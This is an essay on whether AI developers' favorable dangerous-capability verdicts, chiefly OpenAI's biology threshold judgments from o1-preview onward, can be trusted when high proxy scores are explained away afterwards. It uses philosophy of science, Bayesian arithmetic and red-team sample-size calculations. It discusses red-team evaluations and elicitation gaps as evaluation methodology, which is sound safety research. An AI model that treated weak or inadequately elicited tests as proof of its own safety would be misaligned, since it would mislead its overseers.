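# Can capability scores interpreted after the fact count against a favorable risk verdict?

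## What a "below threshold" verdict claims, and the worry about it

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a new model, they test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, attack computer networks or speed up AI research. They publish the results in documents called system cards or model reports. In many of these, developers conclude that the model falls below the level of ability at which the company would have to add stronger safeguards. A published conclusion like this is a *favorable verdict*.

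### From a threat to a verdict

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual routine in four steps. Evaluators first identify a threat, a way the model could cause harm. They then design *proxy tests*, which are safe, measurable tasks that stand in for a dangerous activity such as making a pathogen. Next, they try to get the model to do those tasks. If it can, the company acts, for instance by holding back the release.

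A *capability threshold* links the threat to the action. It is a level of dangerous ability, usually described in words, at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed. Some other industries set numerical limits on risk instead. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year counts as unacceptable. Estimates of the risk from AI are still too unreliable for that, so Koessler and colleagues advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, since evaluators can assess what a model can do more easily than how much harm will follow.

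For example, in the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a companion document written to meet Californian and European rules, uses the same wording for its "Tier 2".

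To decide whether a model has reached High, OpenAI first runs automated tests. They cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea and the purchase of materials to the release. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a performance level OpenAI chose beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached High. The Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results. It can find that the model has reached High, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by outside specialists to get harmful help from the model. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

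The verdict does not depend on the scores alone. OpenAI writes that the determination "also reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which includes, for example, the methodological robustness of the tests. In the 2025 text, this sentence is about findings that a model has reached a threshold. In the 2026 document, OpenAI also applies it to findings that a model has not. If the scores stay under their indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks High capability. If they don't, OpenAI prescribes no particular verdict.

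There is a decent case for this latitude. Test questions leak into training data and graders make mistakes, and if the verdict depended on one number, every such error would affect it. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. But they also list protection against motivated reasoning as an advantage of thresholds, and a company that weighs everything after seeing the scores gives up some of that protection.

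### The gap between the words and the score

OpenAI's definition of High involves a novice, a comparison with the tools of 2021, and a working biological or chemical threat as the outcome. The score on a typical automated test measures only how many questions a model answered correctly, and the test includes none of the three elements in the definition.

Luca Righetti (2024), in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, shows how wide this gap is by comparing results from easier and harder tests. The British government's AI Safety Institute had experts write biology questions that resist a web search. Leading models did about as well as PhD students who had an hour for each question and could look up anything online. The students' result is an *expert baseline*, the score of human specialists on the same test, which evaluators may give as a median, a percentile or a consensus answer.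 Matching it did not show that a model could teach a layperson to build a weapon, because laboratory work also requires adapting a procedure to a particular room and its equipment. Evaluators might therefore next ask models to find out why an experiment failed. FutureHouse, a research organization, ran such a test, and the models of the time scored well below PhD researchers, although the humans had tools that the models lacked.

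Even if a later model passes, a layperson may not know what to ask it, or may lack the practical skill to act on the answer. Addressing that objection requires a study of *uplift*, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with other resources such as the internet. If novices do better at a laboratory exercise with the model, a sceptic can still reply that the exercise was easier than making a weapon.

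For the top of the ladder, Righetti proposes a randomized trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Each would get $50,000, perhaps three months, and a laboratory that could be set up in a garage. Half would have an AI mentor and half only the internet. Even for this trial, he is unsure whether a success rate of 5% or 50% should cause alarm. He also recalls an early OpenAI study of biological risk that treated an expert's mark of 8 out of 10 as a sign of increased concern. The researchers admitted choosing that number fairly arbitrarily.

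OpenAI's examples for its tiers narrow the gap only a little. A Tier 1 model, which is below High, "troubleshoots common failure modes without prompting", while a Tier 2 model gives information that "enables accurate and successful troubleshooting". A high score on a troubleshooting test could fit either description.

Somebody therefore has to decide which score corresponds to the words, and when they decide matters. A developer that decides before testing has an *advance criterion*, a score or result fixed beforehand that would decide or overturn the verdict. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a guide to designing such tests, recommends that evaluators agree on thresholds in the design phase rather than debate them during the evaluation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from the developer Google DeepMind, describes a similar practice of choosing a pass condition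 on a set of tests that would show that a model is a safe distance below the threshold.

### Tests that reassure and tests that alarm

A *rule-out test* is easy enough that clearly failing it would show that a model lacks the dangerous capability. If a model cannot explain why a routine laboratory procedure went wrong, it is unlikely to guide a novice through a much harder one. Barnett and Thiergart set out two conditions that this inference needs. First, passing the test must be necessary for success at the dangerous task, since a model that could do the task another way might fail the test and still be dangerous. Second, the *elicitation* must be adequate, meaning that the testers must have tried hard enough, through tools, prompts, repeated attempts or further training, to bring out the most the model can do. OpenAI regards the results of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound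 on what users may later get from a model.

Passing a test should cause alarm only if a model without the dangerous ability would be unlikely to pass. Righetti's virus trial comes close to meeting this condition, but a set of exam questions does not. OpenAI acknowledges that some tests can help rule out a capability even though passing them does not establish that the model has it. Righetti calls this a "weird one-directionality".

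One-directional tests are useful as long as models fail them. Once models pass such a test, it becomes *saturated*, meaning that scores are too high for it to separate safe levels from dangerous ones. A pass removes the reassurance that a failure would have given, though it does not prove danger. The developer can then look for a harder test. It can also issue a *precautionary verdict*, which treats the model as above the threshold without claiming evidence that it is. OpenAI reports having done this where it could not rule a threshold out. Or the developer can keep the favorable verdict by *explaining away* the score, which means denying that it reflects the dangerous capability.

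The worry is that a developer will accept a low score as evidence that the model is below the threshold, but respond to a high score by calling the test a poor proxy for the real danger, and so reach a "below threshold" verdict either way. Each step can be correct on its own, and a quiz is a poor stand-in for a weapons program. But if the developer would have published the same verdict after either score, the score had no influence on the verdict, and readers can't learn from the verdict what the score means.

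The score can still be informative, whatever the developer concludes from it. A biologist learns something from finding out that a model beats most virologists at troubleshooting. How much a reader can learn from a published score is a separate question from how much the developer's verdict adds. The *likelihood ratio* measures both. It is the probability of a result if the model is above the threshold, divided by the probability of the same result if the model is below it.

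### Three claims in one complaint

Observation could refute a favorable verdict on High in biology, contrary to what critics may mean when they call such verdicts unfalsifiable. High is defined by what novices can do, and a trial like Righetti's could show that they can do it. Holistic judgment can also produce an unfavorable verdict. In September 2026, after collecting more evidence and running further tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the framework's "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity, the level above High, though that case is little evidence about the biology tests.

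A narrower complaint is that no result of the tests that were run could have refuted the verdict. Whether this is true depends on the tests. A developer might run only rule-out tests and see its model pass them all. By the developer's own account, passing these tests establishes nothing, so no combination of scores could have shown that the model was above the threshold. The developer may have been entirely open about this. High scores could still count against the verdict in a weaker way, by removing the grounds for it, provided the developer accepts that a verdict without grounds must be withdrawn.

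The most modest version of the worry is that the developer never said publicly which result would have changed its mind. Anyone can check this by reading the report, though the developer may still have a private criterion. OpenAI says that it sets its indicative thresholds in advance, but its framework gives no figures for them, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the second version, notes that the document does not detail the tests. An undisclosed number may well constrain people inside the company, but outside readers cannot tell whether it exists.

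If no possible observation could refute a verdict, then no test result could either. The converse is not true. When a set of tests is too weak to show danger, a better test might still show it, and a report's failure to say which results would have changed the verdict does not prove that the company would have ignored every result.

The best-known evidence is mainly about what companies fail to disclose. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, published by Zach Stein-Perlman in June 2025, reviews what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published about their dangerous-capability tests. Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that follows the companies' safety practices, found that the companies usually did not explain why their results, many of which looked strong, indicated safety. They also mostly did not say what would change their minds. The problem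 was worst in biology and cybersecurity. He worked from outside the companies, and he allows that some of their choices may have better reasons than the published summaries suggest. His review therefore supports the claim about disclosure well, but gives much less support to the claim that no score would have changed the companies' verdicts.

Stein-Perlman thought the remedy should be easy. The company would report the results, explain how it interprets them, and say what would change its mind. Two months later, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) made a similar request into a reporting standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts, some from the AI companies. They ask developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability, what conditions would falsify their conclusions, and whether they registered those conditions before testing. The standard covers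 only the quality of reporting, so a developer could comply fully even if its tests could not produce an alarming result for any model, however dangerous.

### What depends on the verdict

The verdict decides which safeguards the company has to build. For a model at High in biology, OpenAI requires security controls and, before any external release, protections against misuse. For a model below High, the Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action. A version that OpenAI later distills, fine-tunes or compresses from a model below High also ordinarily needs no additional measures, unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have grown significantly.

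Unfavorable verdicts burden the developer, and even the prospect of one can. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI responded when preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. The company imposed its strictest security requirements on work with the model and kept a significant number of workloads paused until they met the new standard. It estimated that its expanded monitoring, which also covered other advanced models, used computing power equal to roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. A mistaken favorable verdict places no such burden on the developer at the time, and any resulting harm falls largely on other people. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

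Righetti warned in 2024 that models might match experts on every existing test as soon as 2025 or 2026, while many decision-makers would still consider the evidence too weak to justify costly measures. If a model were dangerous by then, he wrote, there might be no test ready whose results could convince them.

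## How a score or a verdict counts as evidence

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory must rule out some possible results. He faulted Marx's theory of history and Freud's psychoanalysis because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts his view, their defenders could adjust them afterwards to explain anything that happened. General relativity, by contrast, predicted a specific bending of starlight near the sun, so astronomers could have refuted it by measuring a different amount. Popper also thought a successful prediction should count in a theory's favor only if it was risky, meaning that people who did not hold the theory would have expected a different result.

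A favorable risk verdict is falsifiable, since a trial with novices could refute it. But on Popper's view, scores that could not have changed the verdict do not count in its favor.

### Why a high score cannot refute a verdict alone

In the early twentieth century, the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem pointed out that scientists never test a hypothesis on its own. They derive a prediction from the hypothesis together with assumptions about instruments and conditions. If the prediction fails, they can conclude only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false.

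Suppose a developer believes that its model is below the threshold and gives it a biology test. To predict a low score, the developer must also assume that models below the threshold fail this test, that the questions did not leak into the training data, and that the graders marked the answers correctly. If the model scores high, at least one of these beliefs is wrong. The developer can reject the verdict that the model is below the threshold, or it can reject one of its assumptions about the test.

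Someone who thinks the model is dangerous has the same freedom after a low score. They can say that the proxy was invalid, that the elicitation was inadequate, or that the developer overlooked a way the model could cause harm. A favorable reading assumes that none of these is true. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to state and justify their assumptions, including these, and conclude that where a developer cannot justify them, nobody should infer anything about the model's capabilities beyond the specific tests.

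A developer that dismisses a high score by calling the test a "poor proxy" may mean one of two things. It may mean that a harmless model can pass, in which case low scores are still reassuring, because a dangerous model would still be expected to pass. Or it may mean that the test has little to do with the danger. Then a dangerous model might fail, and the developer can no longer cite low scores as reassurance, including those of its earlier models. If the developer doesn't say which it means, readers can't tell whether the test is still useful.

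### When revising an assumption is legitimate

Discarding a bad result is sometimes right. In 1919, astronomers photographed a solar eclipse from Brazil and from an island off West Africa to measure how far the sun bends starlight. Two sets of images supported Einstein, and a third, from Brazil, appeared to contradict him. The astronomers rejected the third set on the grounds that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. The philosopher Deborah Mayo defends them because the blurred images were good evidence of the damage. Another philosopher, Hudson, argues that there were reasons to doubt this explanation.

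Imre Lakatos, who developed Popper's ideas, gave a standard for telling good revisions of a theory from bad ones. He thought that scientists keep a "hard core" of claims and adjust a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions when observations go wrong. He accepted such adjustments, but asked whether the adjusted theory predicted a new and unexpected fact, and whether observation then bore out the prediction. Popper called a revision that fails the first test "ad hoc", meaning that it is introduced to remove a particular difficulty and cannot be tested independently.

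This standard applies well to explanations of high scores. If a developer says the test questions had leaked, it should expect the model to do worse on newly written questions of the same difficulty. If it says the model has textbook knowledge but no practical skill, it should expect novices with the model to do no better in a laboratory than novices with the internet. Both explanations came after the score, but further experiments could show either to be wrong. The claim that multiple-choice questions cannot capture the difficulty of making a weapon is true, but it was true before the test, and it implies nothing about this model that anyone could check.

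The philosopher Elie Zahar also counted an explanation as ad hoc if it makes a prediction that nobody tests. This matters here because a developer issues its verdict on a particular date. If it runs the new questions a year after the release, the verdict has rested on an untested explanation for a year. Lakatos judged research programs over long periods, so he would not have condemned a program for one unproductive excuse, but he would have counted a series of them, each fitted to the latest score, heavily against it.

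A subtler problem arises when the developer uses the score itself to decide where the threshold lies. The philosopher John Worrall, drawing on Duhem, gives an example from optics. Physicists can shine sodium light through two slits, measure the pattern of light and dark bands, and calculate the light's wavelength. The wave theory with that wavelength then fits the pattern perfectly. But because the physicists used the pattern to fill in a number the theory had left open, the pattern supports the theory with that wavelength only if there is independent evidence that light is a wave.

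For most proxy tests, the score that corresponds to the capability threshold is a number of this kind. Say a model gets 80% on a troubleshooting test, and the developer concludes that 80% must be below the threshold. The score fits the verdict only because the developer chose the cutoff after seeing the score. It would support the verdict if the developer had separate evidence about the cutoff, such as a study in which novices failed even with help from a model that scored 80%.

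### Bayes' rule and an example

Popper and Lakatos help to sort good explanations from bad ones, but they give no measure of how far a reader should change their mind. Bayes' rule does. In its simplest form it uses odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

*odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio*

The numbers in the following example are round figures chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, not estimates for any real model or test.

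A reader might start out thinking there is a 20% chance that a model is above the threshold, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A model above the threshold has a 90% chance of a high score on the proxy test. A model below it has a 30% chance, because some harmless models know a lot of biology. The likelihood ratio of a high score is 90% divided by 30%, or 3, so a high score raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.75, a probability of 43%. A low score has a likelihood ratio of 10% divided by 70%, or one seventh, and lowers the probability from 20% to 3.4%.

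Before the test, the reader can work out how likely each result is. A high score has a probability of 42% (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) and a low one 58%. Weighting the reader's belief after each result by the probability of that result gives 0.42 × 43% + 0.58 × 3.4%, which is 20%, the belief they started with. For any test and any numbers, the belief a reader should expect to have afterward, on average, equals the belief they have before it. Otherwise the reader could predict which way the test would shift their belief on average, and should have shifted it already.

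If a developer would lower its estimate of a model's risk after a low capability score, it must raise that estimate after a high one.

The alarm may be small, though, which helps explain how a test can rule a capability out without being able to establish it. Suppose 99% of models above the threshold pass an easy test, along with half of those below. Failing lowers the reader's probability that a model is above the threshold from 20% to 0.5%, while passing raises it to 33%. If 90% of the models below the threshold pass too, failing still lowers the probability to 2.4%, but passing raises it only to about 22%. A developer is right to say that passing this second test proves very little. But the developer also can't claim any reassurance from the test, and should never have expected much, since nearly every model passes.

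### What the developer's verdict adds

If the developer instead keeps the score private and publishes only a favorable verdict, the reader has to ask how likely the developer was to issue that verdict in each case. That likelihood depends on what the developer does with high scores.

If the developer issues a favorable verdict only after low scores, the verdict is as informative as a low score, and it lowers the reader's probability that the model is above the threshold from 20% to 3.4%. If the developer also explains away 80% of high scores, whether or not the model is above the threshold, a model above it gets a favorable verdict 82% of the time (10% from low scores and 72% from high scores that the developer explains away). A model below the threshold gets one 94% of the time. Because these rates are so close, the verdict lowers the reader's probability only to 17.9%. If the developer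 explains away every high score, the verdict provides no evidence, and the probability stays at 20%.

Developers can also explain away high scores more often when the model is in fact harmless. A careful developer might find a convincing fault in the test for 90% of the high scores from harmless models, and mistakenly find one for 40% of the high scores from dangerous models. After a favorable verdict from this developer, the reader's probability that the model is dangerous is 10.6%.

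| What the developer does with high scores | Chance of a favorable verdict if the model is above the threshold | Chance if it is below | Likelihood ratio | Reader's probability that it is above, after the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains away none | 10% | 70% | 0.14 | 3.4% |
| Explains away 40% if above, 90% if below | 46% | 97% | 0.47 | 10.6% |
| Explains away 80% in either case | 82% | 94% | 0.87 | 17.9% |
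| Explains away all | 100% | 100% | 1 | 20% |

The careful developer clears 97% of harmless models, compared with 70% for the strict developer, and so avoids many unnecessary safeguards. But it also clears 46% of dangerous models, compared with 10% for the strict developer. Which approach is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The best argument for holistic judgment is that a developer with near-perfect judgment could beat the strict rule on both counts, but that argument depends entirely on how good the judgment is.

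A reader who sees a high score as well as the verdict stays at 43% if they trust no explanation. They also stay there if they know that the developer explains away 80% of high scores whether the model is dangerous or harmless, because the explanation is then no evidence either way. If they know that the developer is the careful one, its explanation brings them down to 25%, which still leaves them more worried than before the test. To cancel the high score, an explanation has to be three times as likely for a harmless model as for a dangerous one. That ratio would have to be 21 to leave the reader as reassured as a low score would have.

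The score and the verdict are therefore separate pieces of evidence. A published high score should raise a reader's concern even if the developer's verdict is uninformative, and a verdict from a developer with good judgment can be informative even if the score stays private. An unfavorable verdict from the careful developer would raise the reader's estimate from 20% to 82%. However, outsiders rarely know which row of the table describes the developer whose verdict they are reading.

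### Whether it matters when the criterion was fixed

Many people would trust a verdict more if the developer had named its criterion before the test. Similarly, scientists who preregister a study record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data. Philosophers and statisticians disagree about whether specifying these things in advance affects the strength of the evidence, and if so, why.

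The case in favor rests on Mayo's idea of *severity*. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it would very probably have failed had it been false. Lakens (2019) builds on this idea in *The value of preregistration for psychological science*, arguing that preregistration lets other people evaluate how capable a test was of showing a prediction to be false. A researcher who tries twenty analyses and reports the best one will often find an effect that is not there, and readers can't tell from the published analysis that the other nineteen were run.

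In the example, the hypothesis is that the model is below the threshold, and the hypothesis passes when the developer issues a favorable verdict. Under the strict policy, a dangerous model would have failed 90% of the time, so the severity is 90%. The severity falls to 54% for the careful developer, to 18% for the one that explains away 80% of high scores, and to zero for the one that explains away all of them. The policies rank in the same order as in the table.

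Mayo (2026) explains in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* that severity does not require choosing a hypothesis in advance. Police may search a whole database for a match to a criminal's DNA and name a suspect only after seeing the data. If false matches are extremely rare, the match is still strong evidence, because an innocent person would almost certainly not have matched. An explanation of a high score can pass a severe test in the same way. If engineers search the training data and find the test questions there word for word, the finding counts just as much even though they searched only because the score was embarrassing.

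Mayo uses a similar case against the philosopher Ronald Giere's view that evidence can never support a hypothesis built to fit it. A teacher who averages a class's exam scores and announces the average has built the claim from the data. Whatever the scores were, the teacher would have announced an average that fitted them, but a false average would not have fitted. A developer that explains away everything, by contrast, would reach the same verdict whatever the data were and whether or not the verdict was true.

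Many Bayesians deny that timing matters in itself. The economist John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that hypotheses proposed in advance seem stronger only because people usually had some other reason to propose them. The philosopher Colin Howson illustrated the point with an urn of black and white tickets. Someone draws many tickets, putting each one back, notes the share of black ones, and then proposes that the urn contains about that share. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though it was built from them.

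On this view, the high score in the example has a likelihood ratio of 3 no matter when the developer chose its criterion, because the 90% and the 30% are facts about models and the test. Mayo objects that if a method ignores how researchers chose their hypotheses, the chance of a false conclusion can grow without changing the method's assessment of the evidence. Some of her opponents accept that this chance matters for planning a study but deny that it matters for interpreting the result.

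Bayesians and Mayo disagree less about favorable verdicts than they seem to. A Bayesian who hears only the verdict must ask how likely the developer was to issue it for a dangerous model. Under the third policy in the table, that probability is 82%. Mayo would treat the same 82% as the error probability and calculate a severity of 18%.

A Bayesian and a follower of Mayo can disagree when a developer that would have explained away any high score happens to publish a low one. The Bayesian puts the probability that the model is dangerous at 3.4%. The follower of Mayo could object that the verdict would have been favorable whatever the score. But she could also disregard the verdict and treat the score as the test, which a dangerous model would have failed 90% of the time by scoring high. The second reading seems right to me, because the developer's readiness to explain away a high score did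 not affect the model's answers.

This holds only if the developer publishes every score. Suppose it runs ten independent tests of this kind and reports only one, on which the model scored low. A model above the threshold has a 65% chance of at least one low score in ten, and a model below it is almost certain to have one. A reader who knows that there were ten tests should therefore lower the probability that the model is above the threshold only to 14%, while a reader who doesn't know will wrongly lower it to 3.4%. Bayesians and followers of Mayo agree that this selection matters, because it changes how likely a dangerous model was to produce the published result.

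Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper’s philosophy*, argues that even people who value severe tests may have little use for preregistration. Popper measured severity by dividing the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis and background knowledge by its probability given background knowledge alone. For a low score in the example, this is 70% divided by 58%, or about 1.2. Popper also wanted the evidence to be surprising, with a background probability well under one half. A low score had a background probability of 58%, so the test was undemanding by his standard. The calculation does not use the date on which the developer chose its criterion.

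Popper could disregard researchers' motives because he relied on other scientists to criticize their arguments in public. That protection is weaker for dangerous-capability tests, because outsiders who cannot see the questions, the model's answers or the details of the elicitation have little to criticize.

Rubin's other argument applies to criteria that a developer may override. If researchers preregister a plan but may depart from it for good reasons, readers cannot work out the error rate, because they do not know how often the researchers would have departed from the plan. OpenAI's indicative thresholds, combined with holistic judgment, leave readers in a similar position. In the example, after a favorable verdict from a developer that can override its criterion, the reader's probability that the model is dangerous could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%, depending on how well the developer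 uses that freedom. It could exceed 20% if the developer were much readier to explain away the scores of dangerous models. Publishing the criterion would still help, because readers could see when the developer had overridden it and go back to the score.

In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020) raise the more basic objection that a statistical test's power to discriminate depends entirely on how well the statistical model matches the underlying theory, so better procedure does little when the match is weak. The example supports their argument if we change it so that 90% of harmless models also score high. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the developer gains nothing by fixing a criterion in advance, publishing it and obeying it. Two of the group, Donkin and Szollosi, later explained in *Unpacking the Disagreement* that they meant that preregistration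 is not diagnostic of good science. Likewise, setting a criterion in advance does not indicate that a test is good.

A reply on the same blog, *A Breakdown of “Preregistration is Redundant, at Best”*, accepts most of the original arguments but defends preregistration as a practical tool against bias. Ideal Bayesian reasoners with fully reported data would not need it, but even astrophysicists need a barrier between the analyst and the data. This distinction seems fair. The quality of the proxy limits what the score can show, and setting a criterion in advance can only stop the developer from wasting the information in the score.

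Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, explain why it can be useful to know whether a theory came before or after the data it fits, even though the timing doesn't matter in itself. A theory with enough adjustable parts can fit the random errors in the data along with the pattern. This is called overfitting, and it makes the theory predict new data badly. They imagine two scientists, Penny and Annie. Penny proposes a theory after seeing some of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie sees all the same data before proposing hers. If both propose the same theory, Penny's successful prediction gives no extra reason to believe it. But her success is some evidence that she did not overfit when we cannot see their theories or methods.

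The statistician Hirotugu Akaike devised a way to score this risk. He estimated how well a model will predict by taking the natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to the data and subtracting the number of adjustable parameters. An extra parameter therefore raises the score only if it makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable.

Excuses for high scores are only loosely comparable to statistical parameters, but explanations do differ in how many assumptions they need. A developer whose model passes four tests might say that the first had leaked, the second was too easy, the third had unclear grading and the fourth used a weak expert baseline. Or it might say that the model has book knowledge without practical skill, and that all four tests measured book knowledge. The second explanation needs one assumption instead of four, and it also predicts what will happen on a fifth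 test. A reader who can inspect the explanations can compare them directly, regardless of when they were given, but one who can see only that the developer explained four high scores after the fact has reason to suspect overfitting.

Advance predictions can also show whether a developer's judgment is reliable. The philosopher Patrick Maher compared someone who correctly predicts 99 coin tosses with someone who recites the results afterwards. We would trust the first person's forecast of the next toss, because 99 lucky guesses are far less likely than a reliable method that we don't understand. If a developer several times explained away a high score and correctly predicted the result of the follow-up test, outsiders would have some reason to place that developer in the second row of the table.

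Committing in advance to how a score will be interpreted can also have a drawback. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén has argued that evidence can be more trustworthy when nobody predicted it, because nobody then had a prediction to protect by manipulating the data. A developer that commits to treating a score of 70% as alarming has a reason to stop its elicitation at 65%. *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses* separates registering a prediction from registering the plan for producing and analyzing the evidence. To guard against Dellsén's worry, a developer would have to fix both the prediction and the plan in advance, including how hard it will try to get a high score.

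A test can also be severe without preregistration. Lakens (2024) lists open laboratory notebooks, sensitivity analyses and robustness checks as alternatives for research that is not suited to preregistration. Like a criterion set in advance, they are meant to let outsiders judge how easily the conclusion could have failed.

### How far a low score can reassure

The example assumes that a dangerous model scores low only 10% of the time. That figure will be higher if the testers do not try hard enough. If it is 40%, and the figure for harmless models is unchanged, a low score reduces the reader's probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to 12.5%, instead of to 3.4%.

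Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, think that current methods cannot solve this problem. They argue that when a model completes a task, testers learn that it can do at least that much. When it fails, it might still succeed with further training or better tools, and testers have no principled way to know when they have reached the limit of its abilities. Barnett and Thiergart therefore accept high scores and question low ones, whereas people who explain scores away do the reverse. They allow that tests could in principle assess misuse by people, provided the testers are better than the attackers at drawing out the model's capabilities.

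Even with perfect elicitation, a clean result may be weak evidence of safety if the dangerous behavior is rare. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how weak it is for red-team tests, in which evaluators send a model prompts meant to provoke harmful output and count how often the prompts succeed. Kaur is affiliated with APIsec Research Labs, a company laboratory, and the result follows from elementary probability that anyone can check.

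Evaluators might use a test of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, to judge whether a model gives harmful output on 0.1% or 0.05% of such prompts. If they see no harmful output, the likelihood ratio for the higher rate over the lower is (0.999 ÷ 0.9995) raised to the power 520, which is 0.77. A model with either rate would probably produce little or no harmful output in so few attempts, so seeing none is only weak evidence for the lower rate. A reader who gave the higher rate a 20% probability before the test would give it about 16% afterward. A single harmful output would have had a likelihood ratio of 1.54 and raised that probability to about 28%.

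A clean test is much stronger evidence when harm is common. If the worse model produces harmful outputs 1% of the time and the better one 0.5%, the same clean test has a likelihood ratio of about 0.07, and 457 prompts without a harmful output are enough to cut the odds of the worse model by a factor of ten. Evaluators would expect about five harmful outputs from the worse model, so even one harmful output in 520 would favor the better model. Kaur therefore concludes that safety tests work well for common harms but fail for rare ones, and that evaluators can calculate in advance which case they are in.

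How much evidence is enough also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Under Kaur's rule, if releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, a developer should go ahead only when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to 100. If the unsafe model has a harm rate of 1% and the safer model has half that rate, getting from even odds to this threshold takes 914 clean prompts. With the safer model still at half the rate, it takes 9,203 prompts at a harm rate of 0.1% and 92,096 at 0.01%. The low score in the earlier example left the odds that the model was unsafe at about 1 to 28, so even the strict developer's favorable verdict would not justify going ahead under this rule.

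Kaur assumed the harm rates, and the formula treats prompts as independent. Real test sets often contain many variations on a few templates, which makes them less informative than their size suggests. With groups of 25 similar prompts and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, a test provides as much information as one with roughly 29% as many independent prompts. The calculation also does not transfer directly to a biology quiz, where a capable model answers many questions correctly. It applies best to capabilities that appear once in many attempts, such as completing a long cyberattack.

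Instead of adding prompts, evaluators can use a test that better separates unsafe models from safe ones. If a skilled red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failure gives as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% rate. A campaign that succeeds against 90% of both gives no evidence. To learn how often a campaign succeeds against unsafe models, evaluators can run the same procedure on a model that they know has the dangerous capability. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such models, but that almost none report how often their tests detect the capability.

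## OpenAI's biology verdicts, from o1-preview to ChatGPT agent

Between September 2024 and July 2025, OpenAI published verdicts on whether its newest models could help a novice make a biological weapon. The verdicts on o1-preview, deep research and o3 were favorable. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, as having reached the High threshold. OpenAI reused several tests from one report to the next, so readers can check whether the scores changed along with the verdict.

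### o1-preview, September 2024

OpenAI rated o1-preview a "medium" risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, up from "low" for the earlier GPT-4o. Under the first version of the Preparedness Framework, a medium-risk model helped existing experts create a known threat, while a high-risk model enabled anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, to create one. A medium rating carried no special commitments, but a high rating would have stopped the release until safeguards had brought the risk down to medium.

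OpenAI raised its risk rating to medium because it had found that o1-preview helped trained experts plan an attack more than Google Search did. It rejected a high rating because "creating such a threat requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". This implies that novices with the model should do no better in a laboratory than novices without it, which can be tested. OpenAI was preparing laboratory tests with Los Alamos National Laboratory, but it released the model before they were finished and relied on three multiple-choice tests instead.

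Luca Righetti reviewed those tests a month later on the blog Planned Obsolescence. In his view, a proxy test supports the claim that a model can't help novices only if the test is clearly easier than helping a novice and the model clearly fails it. A model can fail a test that is harder than the real task and still help novices well in the lab, and if the model does well on the test, the developer has no failure to cite as evidence.

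FutureHouse built ProtocolQA by adding errors to basic molecular biology protocols, or removing details from them, and asking how to fix the procedure. Righetti thought the test harder than many textbook exams but still much easier than real laboratory work, so a clear failure would have been solid evidence that the model could not help. But o1-preview did not clearly fail. A near-final version scored 74.5%, compared with 57% for GPT-4o, and OpenAI noted that the final version reached 81%. OpenAI did not report that FutureHouse's human experts, who could use Google, had scored about 79%, so its readers could not see that the released model had matched them.

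The consultancy Gryphon Scientific and OpenAI wrote a second test, of tacit knowledge, here meaning details that people outside the field would struggle to find. The near-final o1-preview scored 69.1% and GPT-4o 66.7%. OpenAI described this as a non-trivial improvement, but Righetti thought it looked pretty trivial. OpenAI published no score for the final model and no human score. Readers could not judge the scores against 100% either, because hard multiple-choice tests often contain faulty questions. In the virology part of one popular benchmark, 57% of the questions had errors. People outside OpenAI therefore could not tell whether an expert would do better than 69%.

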